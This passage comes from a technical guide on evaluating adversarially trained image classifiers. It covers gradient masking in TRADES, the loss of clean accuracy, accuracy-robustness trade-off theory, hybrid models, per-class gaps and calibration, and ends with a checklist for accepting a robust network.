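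AutoAttack figures are not always comparable between papers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped the FAB attack and cut the steps from 100 to 40 to save computation, which raised every accuracy by about 0.5 points over the RobustBench figures. Several recent methods claim gains of about that size. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks attacks by how close each comes to the smallest harmful change that any of them finds. Testers can use the ranking to choose an attack to add to AutoAttack's standard four.

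### TRADES can mask gradients too

Masking is not confined to exotic defences. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found it in TRADES, one of the most common training methods, which penalises disagreement between the network's answers on clean and attacked pictures. They trained on CIFAR-100 twice with the same settings but different random seeds.

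| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% | 24.3% |
| Masked | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% | 12.2% |

A developer who chose between the runs by their clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would ship the worse network. The risk depends on the penalty weight $\beta$ and the batch size. The next table shows how many runs out of ten were masked, meaning that their accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack.

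| Weight β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A low $\beta$ preserves clean accuracy, but it also raised the risk, as did larger learning rates and datasets with more classes. Some runs later recovered without help.

Li and colleagues detect the problem during training by measuring how much further the loss could still rise if it were linear around the attacked picture $x^k$:

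$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\;\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

A colour value adds nothing to this total if it is already at the edge of its range in the direction of the gradient. A value with a gradient of 0.5 that is 4 levels from that edge adds 0.5 × 4/255, or about 0.008. A total near zero means that PGD has converged, and a sudden jump means that it is failing to converge. When the total passes a threshold, Li and colleagues recommend adding Gaussian noise to the inputs to bring training back to normal.

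### Perturbations left out of training

Withstanding these attacks shows that a network is robust to the changes it trained on. The next test uses changes it did not train on, chosen before training so that the results can't influence the choice. For a network immunised against everyday damage, these are corruption types unlike those in training. For one immunised against ℓ∞ attacks, they are ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, rotations and weather, all at strengths where people still recognise the object. The same tests on a standard network give the baseline.

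The measured benefit of adversarial training depends on the baseline. It raised the accuracy of Spratling's ResNet-18 on corrupted pictures by only about one percentage point. Croce and colleagues found larger gains on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures across many robust networks, especially those trained against ℓ2 attacks.

The worst result on the held-out changes is more informative than the mean. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 defended networks against nine attack types at 20 strengths. Accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing even where the average had improved. Talluri's own tool measured a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 networks.

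A method that is robust at one perturbation budget may not be robust at another. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that "free" adversarial training kept 40.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 28.0% at 12/255, but 0.0% at 16/255, where GradAlign kept 19.6%.

Spratling points out that when a network may refuse to answer, researchers usually test its refusals on pictures of unknown classes and, separately, its accuracy on pictures of known ones. A network can then look robust because it rejects most altered pictures, including those with changes nobody can see. The tester should apply one fixed rejection rule to clean, corrupted, attacked and unknown pictures, and count a rejected picture of a known class as a failure when the change to it is tiny.

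### How much clean accuracy robust networks lose

Papers on robust training seldom report what the same network would have scored without it. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) provides this figure for 186 robust networks on RobustBench. It calculates the difference in clean accuracy between each robust network and two standard ones, the best on the same data and one with a matching architecture.

| Data and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard network | Gap to matched architecture |
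|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

Some captions in the paper contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.5%. The figures in the tables agree with RobustBench and are the ones to use.

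The gap to the best network is the relevant one for a buyer who could deploy any network. It includes the benefit of pretraining on huge collections of pictures. The gap to a matched architecture comes closer to the effect of the training method, but the match is often loose. For 94 networks no standard accuracy exists for the exact architecture, so *VanillaBench* uses the accuracy of a related one. With exact matches only, the mean gaps run from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Many of the robust networks were also trained on extra data that their matched counterparts did not have, so the method itself may reduce accuracy by more than these gaps.

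The best robust networks lose less clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust networks average 5.9 points below the best standard network, and on CIFAR-100 the gap is 21.2 points. The top CIFAR-10 entry, MeanSparse, has 93.6% clean accuracy, so it misclassifies 6.4 of every 100 clean pictures, compared with 0.5 for the best standard network.

The comparison stops at networks from 2024, so it is slightly too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues' 2025 transformer trails the best standard network by only 3.7 points.

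The break-even calculation for the outdoor camera applies to any such loss. If immunisation costs $c$ points on clean inputs and gains $g$ points on attacked ones, the immunised network has the higher average accuracy when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

When a standard network's accuracy under attack is 0%, that share is about 18% for Spratling's ResNet-18 and about 5% for Wu and colleagues' transformer. The average is a poor guide when an attacker needs only one success.

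### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that, on some data, no training method can make a model robust without losing accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Their example, like Tramèr and Boneh's, has one strong input and 3,072 weak ones whose sum has the right sign 99.9% of the time. Here the strong input matches the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The attacker has only the ℓ∞ attack, which can change each input by up to 0.108. That is enough to reverse the averages of the weak inputs but not to flip the sign of the strong one.

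| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the weak inputs | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Uses only the strong input | 95% | 95% |
| Any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy | 99% or more | at most 19% |

The limit in the last row follows from counting errors. The strong input is misleading in 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of those cases wrong. On the rest, it follows the weak inputs. If an attacker reverses the weak inputs of an ordinary example, it looks exactly like a misleading example of the other class, so the classifier gets at least four-fifths of the ordinary examples wrong. Ordinary examples make up 95% of the data, so accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

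The argument depends on the strong input being wrong some of the time. If it were always right, a classifier that used it alone would be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in 2020, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, that real image datasets are closer to this case. They found that the closest CIFAR-10 pictures with different labels are about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, or 54 levels out of 255. Changing both pictures by the full budget of 8/255 brings them at most 16 levels closer, so the sets of permitted changes around pictures of different classes never overlap. A smooth function therefore exists that labels every picture and every permitted change correctly. Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on training methods that generalise badly or produce networks whose outputs change too sharply with the input, and report that adding dropout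 to robust training improves its generalisation.

The existence of a classifier doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from 50,000 pictures. The construction uses distances to the correctly labelled data. The obvious way to imitate it is to give each new picture the label of its nearest training picture, but this scores below 40% on CIFAR-10. Distances between photographs also don't show what the images between them look like. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a strong attack within the budget can erase a picture's class, which would put some wrong labels into the training. In a lecture, Fort showed two attacked pictures and a short list of classes, and most of the audience saw a road where the original showed a house and a mountain where it showed the sea.

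Part of the loss in clean accuracy seems to bring no gain in robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied the CIFAR-10 training pictures that a ResNet-18 classifies correctly but misclassifies after a perturbation of only a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attack on these pictures during training had almost no effect on the final robustness and could raise clean accuracy, whereas weakening it on the other pictures destroyed much of the robustness. The same group had proposed the dummy-class defence, so their new method should also be tested with an attack designed for it.

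Hybrids avoid some of the loss by running a standard and a robust network together and mixing their probabilities:

$$p(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{standard}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x)$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.75$ and the input is a picture of a cat. On the clean picture, the robust network wrongly favours "dog", with a probability of 0.45 against 0.35 for "cat". The standard network gives "cat" 0.99, so the mixture picks "cat" by 0.51 to 0.34. Under attack, the standard network gives "dog" a probability of 1. If the robust network still gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.1, the mixture stays with "cat", by 0.53 to 0.33. The method works as long as the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. MixedNUTS (2024) increases this difference in confidence before mixing. On CIFAR-100, where robust training lowers clean accuracy the most, it gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy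 and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy.

*VanillaBench* reports the smallest CIFAR-10 gap, 4.27 points, for MixedNUTS, but that figure is based on the 95.23% accuracy of an earlier hybrid from the same group. MixedNUTS scores 95.19% without an attack and about 70% under attack. A hybrid has to run two networks for every answer, and a tester has to attack the mixture as a whole.

The two-feature example proves that a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can exist, but the distances in real data suggest that it need not be large for photographs. Results on CIFAR-10 over the past few years support this, as more data and better networks have raised both accuracies together. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the remaining gaps are too large to dismiss.

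### Losses that average accuracy hides

Robust training lowers accuracy more on some classes than on others. Xu, Liu and colleagues reported in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021) that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 93% clean and 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's cars, but 65% and 17% on its cats. Standard training produced no comparable gap. Croce and colleagues found the same pattern across many networks, with accuracy on deer falling unusually far under ℓ∞ attacks. The gaps between classes shrank as overall robustness improved, although some training methods produced wider gaps than others at the same level of robustness.

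Most of the ℓ∞-robust networks that Croce and colleagues examined were also underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. The average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 21 percentage points for the robust networks and 4 for the standard one, and the worst case reached 70. A network that reports 60% confidence may be right about 80% of the time, which matters if the operator sends low-confidence pictures to a person. Rescaling all scores by one constant after training removes much of this gap. Robust networks were also worse at detecting pictures that belonged to none of their classes.

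Robust networks need extra computing in training, use and testing. Adversarial training takes several times as long as standard training, unless the developer uses a fast method, which needs closer supervision. Robust networks also tend to be large, so each answer takes more computation. A widely used robust CIFAR-10 design has 267 million weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Testing takes longest for the most robust networks, because AutoAttack runs up to 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 further queries on each image that the network still classifies correctly.

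### A checklist for accepting or rejecting an immunised network

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines as three essentials: adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks, and proof that the attacks have converged. The list below also covers the drawbacks of immunising a network.

1. Write down the perturbation set and budget before testing, and have people confirm that they can still label the altered inputs.
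2. Test the exact weights that will go into use, on at least 1,000 held-back inputs. At 50% accuracy, 1,000 inputs give a standard error of 1.6 points and 100 inputs give 5.
3. Increase the steps and restarts of PGD until accuracy stops falling, then look for the five signs of masking. Reject the network's robustness figure if any appears.
4. Run the full AutoAttack. If it prints a warning, or the network contains anything beyond ordinary layers and adversarial training, commission an adaptive attack, preferably from someone who did not build the defence.
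5. Save the attacked inputs, and let a separate program check that each lies within the budget.
6. Test the held-out changes, and reject the network if it does worse than a standard one on any change that users are likely to meet.
7. Compare clean accuracy with a standard network of the same architecture and with the best one available, and set the loss against the expected share of attacked inputs.
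8. Set a minimum accuracy for each class, clean and under attack, and reject a network that falls below it for any class where an error is dangerous.
9. Recalibrate the stated probabilities, and measure the computing time per answer on the hardware that will run the network.
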